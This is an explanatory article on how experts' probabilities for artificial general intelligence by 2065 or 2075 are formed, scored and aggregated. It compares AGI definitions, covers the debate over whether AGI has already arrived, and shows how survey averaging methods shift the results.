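# How likely is artificial general intelligence by 2065 or 2075? How experts' probabilities are made and how reliable they are

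## What does "60 percent by 2075" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive work, though people disagree about the exact threshold. Nobody has a settled theory of whether or when it will arrive, but there are many forecasts, most of which give a probability that it will arrive by a certain date.

The forecasts come from four kinds of source. Surveys send a questionnaire to AI researchers, sometimes to thousands at once. Expert panels and forecasting tournaments use a smaller, selected group, who give reasons for their forecasts and are often questioned again later. Crowd platforms pool predictions from anyone who wants to make one. One such website, Metaculus, has nearly 2,000 responses to its AGI question, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Numerical models calculate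 a date from trends in quantities such as computing power.

Suppose one of these sources gives AGI a 30 percent chance by 2065 and a 60 percent chance by 2075. These numbers are only an example to show how such forecasts work. They don't come from a particular survey, though some older surveys have similar results.

### A price for a bet

A probability of AGI by a given date expresses how strongly someone believes it will arrive by then. A weather forecaster can base a 60 percent chance of rain on how often it rained on similar days, but there are no similar cases to count for AGI. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives a medical example. The surgeon who performed the first heart transplant gave his patient a 70 percent chance of survival, though there had been no earlier operations to count. The figure made no sense as a frequency, but it did make sense as a statement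 of how strongly the surgeon believed the patient would live. A 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy says that its AGI figures "represent reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances."

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes how the mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured degrees of belief using bets. Your probability for an event is the price, in dollars, at which you would be willing either to buy or to sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who holds the 30/60 view would buy or sell such a bet on AGI existing by 2075 for 60 cents.

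Betting also shows why a forecaster's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Suppose she prices the 2065 ticket at 30 cents, the 2075 ticket at 60, and a ticket on the decade in between at only 20. A bettor can sell her the 2075 ticket for 60 cents and buy the other two from her for 50. If AGI comes by 2075, each owes the other a dollar, and if it doesn't, neither owes anything, so he keeps 10 cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call probabilities coherent if no one can make a Dutch book against the person who holds them.

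Real bets on AGI would be awkward. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man in Britain who, at the solar eclipse of August 1999, bet on the end of the world and stood to win a million pounds, which he could not have collected. A winning bet on AGI is more likely to be paid, but nobody knows what a dollar will be worth to the winner after AGI arrives, and few people want to tie up money for 49 years. The usual solution is to ask what price you would consider fair, whether or not you place the bet.

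However, a person who gives AGI a 1 percent chance by 2075 can be just as coherent as one who gives it 99 percent, so most readers adopt an expert's number, as they do with the weather. For AGI, it is unclear who that expert is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI researchers know the subject but have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, have that skill but mostly don't know the subject. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

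### The curve and its midpoint

The 30 and 60 percent figures are two points on a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. The curve can flatten but never fall, because an event that has happened by 2065 has also happened by 2075. It may never reach 100 percent, because AGI may never arrive.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) prints several such curves year by year. In 2019, one group of machine-learning researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 2 percent chance of arriving by 2030, 18 percent by 2050, 37 percent by 2065 and 49 percent by 2075. Those answers are now out of date. They predate ChatGPT, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers put the 50 percent point at 2047. The 2019 table is still a good example of a whole curve.

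The median date is the year in which the curve crosses 50 percent. For the 30/60 pair, that is around 2071 if the probability rises smoothly between the two stated years. When people say they have "a two-year timeline," they usually mean the median. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a note on the forum LessWrong, explains that the average arrival date doesn't work because it is undefined if you put any probability on AGI never arriving.

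Averages cause trouble across people as well. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which respondents could pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never". Asked when high-level machine intelligence would reach a 50 percent chance, the middle respondent chose 2040. The mean of the answers was 2081, because a few very distant years drag a mean a long way. (The middle respondent's year for a 10 percent chance was 2022, which has since passed without any general agreement that such a machine exists. A 10 percent forecast allows for that.)

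In this literature, "median" can mean the midpoint of one person's curve or the middle person in a group. A headline date is often the midpoint of the middle person's curve.

A further trap is the small word "if". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April–May 2026 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI specialists and forecasters. Its headline is a median of 2050. But the panel answered in two steps. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree AGI exists, and then, supposing that happens, put the midpoint at 2050. Half of 80 percent is 40, so the expert view comes to roughly 40 percent by 2050. It crosses 50 percent some years later. (The multiplication is rough, because it combines medians from two different questions.)

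### What happens after 2065?

A cumulative figure does not show how fast the probability builds up, which is what a reader most needs to check. Readers can check this with the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before.

Take the 30/60 pair and imagine that 2065 has ended without AGI. The forecaster had put 30 percent on its arriving by then, so 70 percent remains. Of that 70, she had put 30 on the next ten years:

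0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43

That is a 43 percent chance of AGI in a single decade. The chance of getting through all ten years without AGI is 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. If the yearly chance *h* is constant, then (1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.57, which gives *h* = 0.054. For the 39 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2065, the same calculation is (1 − *h*)³⁹ = 0.70, which gives an *h* of only 0.009.

| Period | Chance of AGI, if none before | Average per year |
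|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 to end of 2065 | 30% | 0.9% |
| End of 2065 to end of 2075 | 43% | 5.4% |

The yearly chance rises sixfold, so no constant rate can produce both probabilities. If the chance had stayed at 0.9 percent a year, the probability by 2075 would be 36 percent. A constant rate of about 1.9 percent a year would give 60 percent by 2075, but it would also give 52 percent by 2065.

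One reasonable explanation for the jump is growing effort. If each unit of research has a small chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance rises as research grows. A sixfold rise in that chance would then need roughly a sixfold increase in effort, and the forecaster should be able to say where the increase would come from. The Open Philanthropy report estimates the chance of AGI from the viewpoint of someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has heard each year only how much research and computing had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* gives the report's central result as an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, given none so far, or about half a percent a year. The method deliberately uses very little information about AI itself, and forecasts that do take account of recent progress have moved much earlier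 since 2021.

The forecaster may instead have a particular date in mind. A bell curve centred on 2072, with a standard deviation of 13 years, passes through both points. On this curve, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, climbs steeply but without a sudden jump, from under 0.2 percent in 2040 to more than 7 percent in 2075. This is a remarkably confident forecast for a technology nearly half a century away, as it leaves only about a 5 percent chance of AGI by 2050. By contrast, Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that when experts continue to disagree this much, most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates.

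The jump from 30 to 60 percent may also not reflect a deliberate judgment. Both are round numbers, and a person who answers two questions separately may never calculate the difference. If the numbers summarise a group's answers, the method of combining them can also affect the size of the jump. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which explanation is right, but we can use it to work out what to ask.

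### Keeping score

A standard way to grade probabilities once outcomes are known is to check their calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 30 percent of the events they give a 30 percent chance will happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check on 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained more often when forecasters gave higher probabilities, but only half the time when they gave a chance of 80 percent or more.

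Calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who gives the long-run average every day will be well calibrated and tell you nothing about tomorrow. The measure Brier proposed, now called the Brier score, also rewards telling one occasion from another. In its common form it is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For "60 percent by 2075" the two possible results are:

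- AGI by 2075: (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16
- No AGI by 2075: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36

Brier's own version adds up the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are double these and range from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42.

Under this score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 60 percent and says so has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Saying 100 percent to sound bold worsens the expected score to 0.40.

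AGI forecasts are hard to score because accuracy is judged on average, over many forecasts, and AGI will arrive once or not at all. If it arrives in 2070, a forecaster who gave 30 percent by 2065 and 60 percent by 2075 scores 0.09 and 0.16, where 0 is perfect. Those are respectable scores, but a rival who said 2 percent and 99 percent would score almost perfectly. He may have known something, or he may have been reckless and lucky, and one event isn't enough to tell which. Nor would AGI's failure to appear by 2075 refute the 60 percent forecast, which left a 40 percent chance of that outcome. It takes something like a hundred resolved questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 60 percent predictions come true 60 percent of the time from one whose 60 percent predictions come true half the time.

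AGI by the end of 2030 would be a partial exception. If the yearly chance before 2065 is a steady 0.9 percent, the pair of probabilities implies less than a 4 percent chance of AGI by then. Its arrival would give that forecast a Brier score of 0.93, close to the worst possible, and would be serious evidence against whatever method produced the pair. Four more years without AGI would be hardly any evidence for the method, since nearly everyone with a long timeline expects the same. They would count more against short timelines, such as the average 25 percent chance by 2029 that Metaculus forecasters gave in February 2026.

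Before the event, we can therefore judge reliability only indirectly. One way is to examine who answered, what they took AGI to mean, and how someone turned the answers into a curve. Another is to check forecasts of other AI events, many of which have come due. In 2022, as 80,000 Hours recounts, AI researchers expected that AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. That forecast was clearly too late, but it concerned a narrow task only a few years away. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short-range, well-specified questions may not carry over to long-range, vague ones. The only evidence about forecasts made this far ahead comes from other fields, where people made forecasts decades ago and the dates have now passed.

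## What would count as AGI, and who decides?

AGI has no universally accepted definition. Sarma and colleagues treat it as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, and different forecasts concern different concepts in that family. To be checkable, a forecast such as "60 percent by 2075" needs a definition of AGI and a way of deciding whether any AI meets it.

### The definitions behind the forecasts

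The largest surveys of AI researchers use two definitions, and each respondent sees only one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines one of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point at which machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. AI Impacts told respondents to exclude tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption."

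Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put it 69 years later than HLMI, even though the two sound similar, since an occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the definition requires only that someone could build the machines.

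The LEAP panel uses a narrower and much more exact definition. The 2026 version from the Forecasting Research Institute covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. In every one of them, the AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. If an accountant's job consisted of 20 such tasks, an AI that failed at more than two of them would not count as AGI, however good it was at every other job.

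A footnote to the same post summarises the definition differently, as AI that exceeds "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person in a profession is much harder than beating someone just inside the top tenth, so AI could easily meet the two definitions at different dates.

On Metaculus, forecasters predict when a single AI system will pass a list of tests. There is a "weak" list and a "strong" one. For the weak version, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, the system must:

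- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice test that needs everyday knowledge
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

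The strong version comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. It requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine. The copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold allows the judges to send images and audio as well as text. The system must also average 90 percent on an exam covering many academic subjects, with no subject below 75, solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent. The question was still open on Metaculus in December 2026, with an estimate of 15 April 2030. In October 2025 the estimate had been October 2033.

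The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition includes no number and no limit on cost, and it is unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) separates how many tasks an AI can do from how well it does them. As Todd explains, a "competent" AGI matches the 50th percentile of skilled people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" AGI matches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligence outperforms everyone. The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill, so an AI would have to diagnose patients as well as a doctor, not just better than a randomly chosen adult. The tasks include metacognitive ones (thinking about one's own thinking), such as planning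 and self-evaluation.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with a score based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. The paper divides each domain into narrower abilities and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. Anyone can grade a model by hand against the specified tasks, and a score of 100 percent means AGI.

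GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed only these two models, so newer models have no official score.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the ten domains in advance stops people from declaring success by picking the domains in which a system excels. But the paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which excellent processing speed earns nine points even if the system can retain nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and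 colleagues accept that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores beside it.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude any test based on money, arguing that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

| Definition | How much must it do? | Physical work? | Cost limit | Capability or deployment? |
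|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than people | Capability |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than people | Capability |
| LEAP (2026) | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Five times human labor | On sale, but not necessarily in wide use |
| Metaculus "weak" | Four tests | No | None | Publicly announced |
| Metaculus "strong" | Four tests | Yes, the model car | None | Publicly announced |
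| OpenAI charter | "Most" valuable work | Unclear | None | Capability |
| "Levels of AGI", competent | A wide range of tasks | No | None | Capability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All ten cognitive domains | No | None | Capability |

None of these definitions requires AI to have changed the economy, so a forecast of AGI by 2065 is not a forecast that most people will have lost their jobs by then. The definitions also differ on cost. An AI that did a lawyer's work perfectly at a hundred times a lawyer's price could count as AGI for Google DeepMind or for Hendrycks and colleagues, but it would not meet the HLMI, FAOL or LEAP definitions.

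### Testing an imagined system

Suppose an AI proves theorems and writes software better than anyone alive. It is as good as an excellent professional at other desk work, but only if it already knows everything the job requires, because it cannot learn on the job. It also cannot do manual work.

The AI fails HLMI and FAOL because it lacks manual skill and can't, for example, mend a roof. It fails the strong Metaculus question because it can't assemble the model car. The other definitions don't require manual skill, but under most of them the missing memory counts against the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues would take off all ten points for long-term memory storage, leaving at most 90 percent. They discuss this case and call it a form of amnesia that would severely limit the system despite its high score. Todd counts learning from experience among the metacognitive skills, so the AI would probably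 fall short of "competent" too. Under LEAP's definition, the AI fails if there is any desk occupation in which people must learn more than a tenth of the tasks on the job, and it would be surprising if there were none.

That leaves the weak Metaculus question and OpenAI's charter. On the Metaculus question, the imagined AI would easily do well on the SAT but might get stuck on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which it has to learn by playing, unless it could hold all the hours of play in its working memory. Under the charter, you could argue either way. Someone who measures valuable work by wages and thinks mainly of office jobs might well call this system AGI already.

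Now suppose engineers solve the memory problem but make no progress on robots. The AI meets the criteria of the weak Metaculus question, reaches at least "competent" on Google DeepMind's scale, may score 100 percent on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure, and meets LEAP's definition if it is cheap enough. It still doesn't meet the criteria for HLMI, FAOL or the strong Metaculus question. If capable robots took another 20 years, two forecasters who agreed about every future event in AI could still give dates for AGI 20 years apart because they used different definitions.

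Definitions also differ on whether one system has to do everything. HLMI requires only "machines", so an AI that excels at desk work and a separate robot could meet it together, while Metaculus requires a single unified system. This difference already matters in practice. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) recounts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced the company's proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's public model, GPT-6 Astra, only formalized and verified the proof. Someone who credits Astra with the proof is treating the abilities of two systems as those of one.

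### Three ways of deciding

Forecasters have tried three ways of deciding whether AGI has arrived: a checklist of tests, the judgment of a named person, and a majority vote of a panel.

A checklist looks like the most objective way to define AGI. Metaculus uses one, and so did the "advanced AI" question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The XPT question required an AI to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and to be skilled at answering expert questions, solving interview-level programming problems, and playing the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

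But tests become outdated quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose goals and rules an AI must work out for itself. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 percent with the standard software for connecting it to the test and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. If a forecasting question had set the pass mark at 80 percent, the answer would have depended on which software the testers used. ARC Prize warns that mastering the test does not prove AGI.

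Minor conditions can also keep a question open long after AI has reached the abilities the question was meant to track. Metaculus's weak question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. This is hard to check, because today's models learn from a large part of the internet and their developers rarely disclose what the training data included. In the Turing test, a judge might identify a chatbot by asking it to break its developer's rules, but its refusal would have little to do with how intelligent it is.

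The XPT's other AGI question was how likely Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would be to affirm that AGI exists. A knowledgeable judge can ignore technicalities and notice when a system has passed a test by a trick. But forecasters then have to predict what Bostrom means by AGI and how cautious he is, as well as how AI will progress. He may also not live long enough to settle the question, which ran to 2100, since he was born in 1973 and would be 92 in 2065.

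This choice may have affected the numbers. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median superforecaster gave about a 21 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Either they expected Bostrom to accept something much weaker, or they had not compared their two answers.

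Under LEAP's panel resolution, AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it has. A panel can continue without any one member and can weigh evidence that nobody foresaw when writing the question. But it dates AGI late, because a majority may not agree until years after the system appeared.

The more serious weakness is that the panel's standard for AGI can drift. By 2065 few of the present panelists will still be serving, and their successors will have grown up with different machines. They may call something AGI because everyone around them does, or refuse to because abilities that astonished people in 2026 have become ordinary. A written definition limits this drift but can't prevent it, because somebody must still judge what counts as an "economically useful" task. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the meaning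 of AGI has already shifted since the term spread beyond technical papers.

In autumn 2023, Elon University's research center Imagining the Digital Future asked whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI has been achieved. Of 231 experts and analysts, 45 percent thought it very or somewhat likely, 49 percent thought it very or somewhat unlikely, and 6 percent didn't know. The 45 percent is a share of respondents, not the group's estimate of the probability of consensus. Three years later, some prominent people say that AGI has been achieved, and others flatly deny it.

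### Has AGI already arrived?

The most careful case that AGI already exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego start from a common informal definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do," and remove requirements that we don't impose on each other. They argue that an AI needn't know everything or do every task well, because no person does, and that it needn't think the way people do.

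The four authors want to judge machines' intelligence the way we judge other people's, by what they say and do. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. The authors hold that the best language models had passed the first two. In one Turing test, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, far more often than they identified the real people as human. The authors conclude that we should credit the models with general intelligence, since we credit individual humans with it on weaker evidence.

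They answer the usual objections by arguing that intelligence doesn't depend on movement, since Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They also argue that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, since people have false memories, and that an oracle that only ever answered questions could be intelligent without having goals of its own.

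Some of these answers are too quick. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that the authors define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as bias towards humans. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the old objection that a look-up table with a stored reply to every possible message could pass any purely behavioral test without having any intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the authors switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as though the two were the same.

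In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that recent writers have weakened it to success on benchmarks. They add that very different processes can produce the same output. When people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, their ratings often matched. But where evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently.

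They played down AI's results in mathematics as rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on problems that were merely obscure. An AI has since produced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known. Their point about underlying processes has held up better, but it doesn't affect most of the forecasts, because every definition in the table above concerns what AI can do. A machine that did all human work well and cheaply would count as HLMI even if it used a gigantic look-up table.

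Todd's reply is more practical. Writing before GPT-6, he listed things AI still did worse than almost all humans, including projects lasting more than a couple of days and learning from experience over more than about a week. He concluded that AGI did not yet exist under the most prominent definitions.

The argument resumed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and welcomed his audience to "the AGI era." Bauschard (2026) stresses in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI made no official declaration. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted that "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society observes that neither man gave a definition or a test.

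Gary Marcus, who wrote the earlier reply with two others, called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." But *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of changing the criteria himself. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in this dispute he used a list of ten tasks from a bet instead. He and Miles Brundage had proposed that an AI completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester thinks several of the ten are closer to superintelligence. There is therefore pressure both to loosen the term and to tighten it, which is a problem for anyone relying on a panel to apply it consistently for 40 years.

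But the announcements changed little under the definitions that the main forecasts use. Machines can't yet do every task or every occupation, so HLMI and FAOL clearly haven't arrived. LEAP's definition requires excellence in every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody has demonstrated that.

### Do uneven abilities rule out a threshold?

Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. People's abilities tend to go together. Anyone who can do research mathematics can almost certainly manage a file system, so it makes sense to speak of a general human level. An AI may be far above that level in one ability and far below it in another. The objection is that no particular moment would then count as the arrival of AGI, so a probability of AGI by 2075 doesn't refer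 to a definite event.

Some of this is true. Chen and his colleagues concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary." Todd agrees that the range of tasks and the level of skill both vary continuously. One of his readers points out that the human standard changes too, because a mathematician with good software can do far more than one with a pencil. LEAP deals with this by fixing the standard at human performance in 2025, although many professionals were already using AI by then.

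But a concept can be meaningful even if its boundary is blurred. Chen and his colleagues note that a human clearly has general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, wherever one draws the line. Todd draws it at the human level for a practical reason. An AI with large gaps in its abilities remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that can do almost everything people do is more like an addition to the workforce and could take over AI research itself.

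A forecast needs only a rule that somebody can apply, and the rule may be arbitrary, just as 18 is an arbitrary but usable voting age. The choice of rule matters more when an AI's abilities are uneven. If all its skills improved together, it would be able to do "most tasks" and "every task" at nearly the same time. When they improve unevenly, the date for "every task" depends on the weakest skill, which may lag by decades, so an HLMI forecast is largely a forecast of when machines will learn the last task.

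Todd would rather replace AGI with several narrower milestones, such as automating coding, AI research, most remote work and, finally, most economically important tasks, including physical ones. Forecasters could then give each milestone its own probability curve. That would remove much of the confusion, but not all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, even when they use the same definition.

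## How does a survey turn many guesses into one curve?

A survey usually publishes a single curve for a group whose members disagree widely. In the October 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), AI researchers estimated how likely high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was within 40 years. At least 15 percent of them gave it a 10 percent chance or less, and at least 15 percent gave it 95 percent or more. Two analysts can produce curves from the same survey with midpoints decades apart, because each step from the invitation to the final average involves a choice.

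### Whom ESPAI asks, and what

AI Impacts sends ESPAI to people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, and wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods puts the response rate at 15 percent, which is not unusually low for such a large survey. The *FAQ* cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median response rate across 199 surveys was 26 percent, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10 percent.

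AI Impacts paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to answer. These measures reduce the bias from who chooses to respond but can't eliminate it.

No respondent answers every question, because most questions are assigned at random to a fraction of the sample. In 2023, only 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one on full automation of labor (FAOL). Because the assignment is random, each group should hold roughly the same views as the whole sample, so the large gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates comes from differences in the questions rather than in the people who answered them.

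Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half get fixed-years questions, which ask for the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half get fixed-probabilities questions, which ask how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Fixed-years questions consistently produce later forecasts, but ESPAI combines the answers to both kinds in its published curves.

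### Joining up three points

A respondent's three points don't show what they think about 2065 unless one falls on that year. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fill the gaps by fitting a gamma distribution to each person's answers.

A gamma distribution describes certain waiting times. Suppose AGI needed three breakthroughs, one after another, and each had the same small chance of coming in any given month. The time until the third breakthrough would then follow a gamma distribution very closely. Its general form makes the probability of arrival around year *t* proportional to

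*t*^(*k* − 1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter period. In the example *k* would be 3, but it needn't be a whole number. A computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that bring the cumulative curve closest to the respondent's three points. It measures closeness by squaring the gap in probability at each point and adding up the squares.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can usually match two of the points but not all three. It also climbs towards 100 percent over time, so it can't represent a belief that AGI may never arrive. Respondents enter their numbers but never see the curve, so they can't object to it.

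*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) checked how well the curves fit. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases the curve ran through two of the points and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. The respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's were several thousand to 1, but squaring the gaps treats this as an error of about ten percentage points, no worse than confusing 50 percent with 60.

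### Three researchers and three averages

Suppose that three invented researchers answer the HLMI question at the end of 2026. Ana and Carla get the fixed-probabilities version and Ben gets the fixed-years version. Fitting a gamma curve to each set of answers gives these probabilities:

| | Answers | By 2065 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 81% | 89% |
| Ben | 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20, 40% within 40 | 39% | 50% |
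| Carla | 10% in 80 years, 50% in 200, 90% in 400 | 2% | 3% |

Ana's answers match the real median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023. Her curve has *k* = 1.6 and *θ* = 15.4 years, and it passes within about half a percentage point of her three points. Ben's and Carla's curves fit about as well.

The next step is to combine the three curves. ESPAI takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year. Another option is the median, which is the middle probability. A third is the geometric mean of odds, which requires converting each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). For 2065, the odds are 81/19 = 4.26 for Ana, 39/61 = 0.64 for Ben and 2/98 = 0.020 for Carla. Their product is 0.056, and its cube root is 0.38. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.38 / 1.38, or 28 percent.

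| Method | By 2065 | By 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 41% | 47% |
| Median | 39% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 28% | 39% |

The same three people's guesses therefore give AGI a 28 to 41 percent chance by 2065, depending on the method. The method also affects how fast the probability rises. Between 2065 and 2075, the median climbs 11 points but the mean climbs only 6 or 7, because Ana's curve has already risen most of the way and Carla's has barely started to rise.

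The methods differ mainly in how they treat extreme answers. If Carla's probability for 2065 were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, the mean would fall by less than a percentage point and the median wouldn't move, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 28 to 12 percent. Its supporters see this as an advantage because one in a thousand is a much stronger claim than one in fifty, and they think an average should reflect that. But it is an advantage only if Carla has good grounds for such confidence. If she said zero, this method would make the group's probability zero too, whatever Ana and Ben thought.

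This makes the method unusable on the raw ESPAI data, because many respondents answer 0 or 100 percent. When Adamczewski replaced everything below about 10 percent with 10, and everything above 90 with 90, the geometric mean of odds came out close to the arithmetic mean. In the example, raising Carla's 2 percent to 10 likewise gives a geometric mean of 40 percent, against an arithmetic mean of 41. In effect, ESPAI's averaging ignores how far beyond 10 or 90 percent anyone goes. Adamczewski finds that hard to defend when the survey asked half the respondents to name the years in which their probability would reach 10 and 90 percent.

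Averaging dates instead of probabilities is worse. Ana's, Ben's and Carla's forecasts reach 50 percent in 2046, 2075 and 2226. The mean of those years is 2116, 41 years after Ben's date. In the real 2023 data, the median time to a 50 percent chance of FAOL was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

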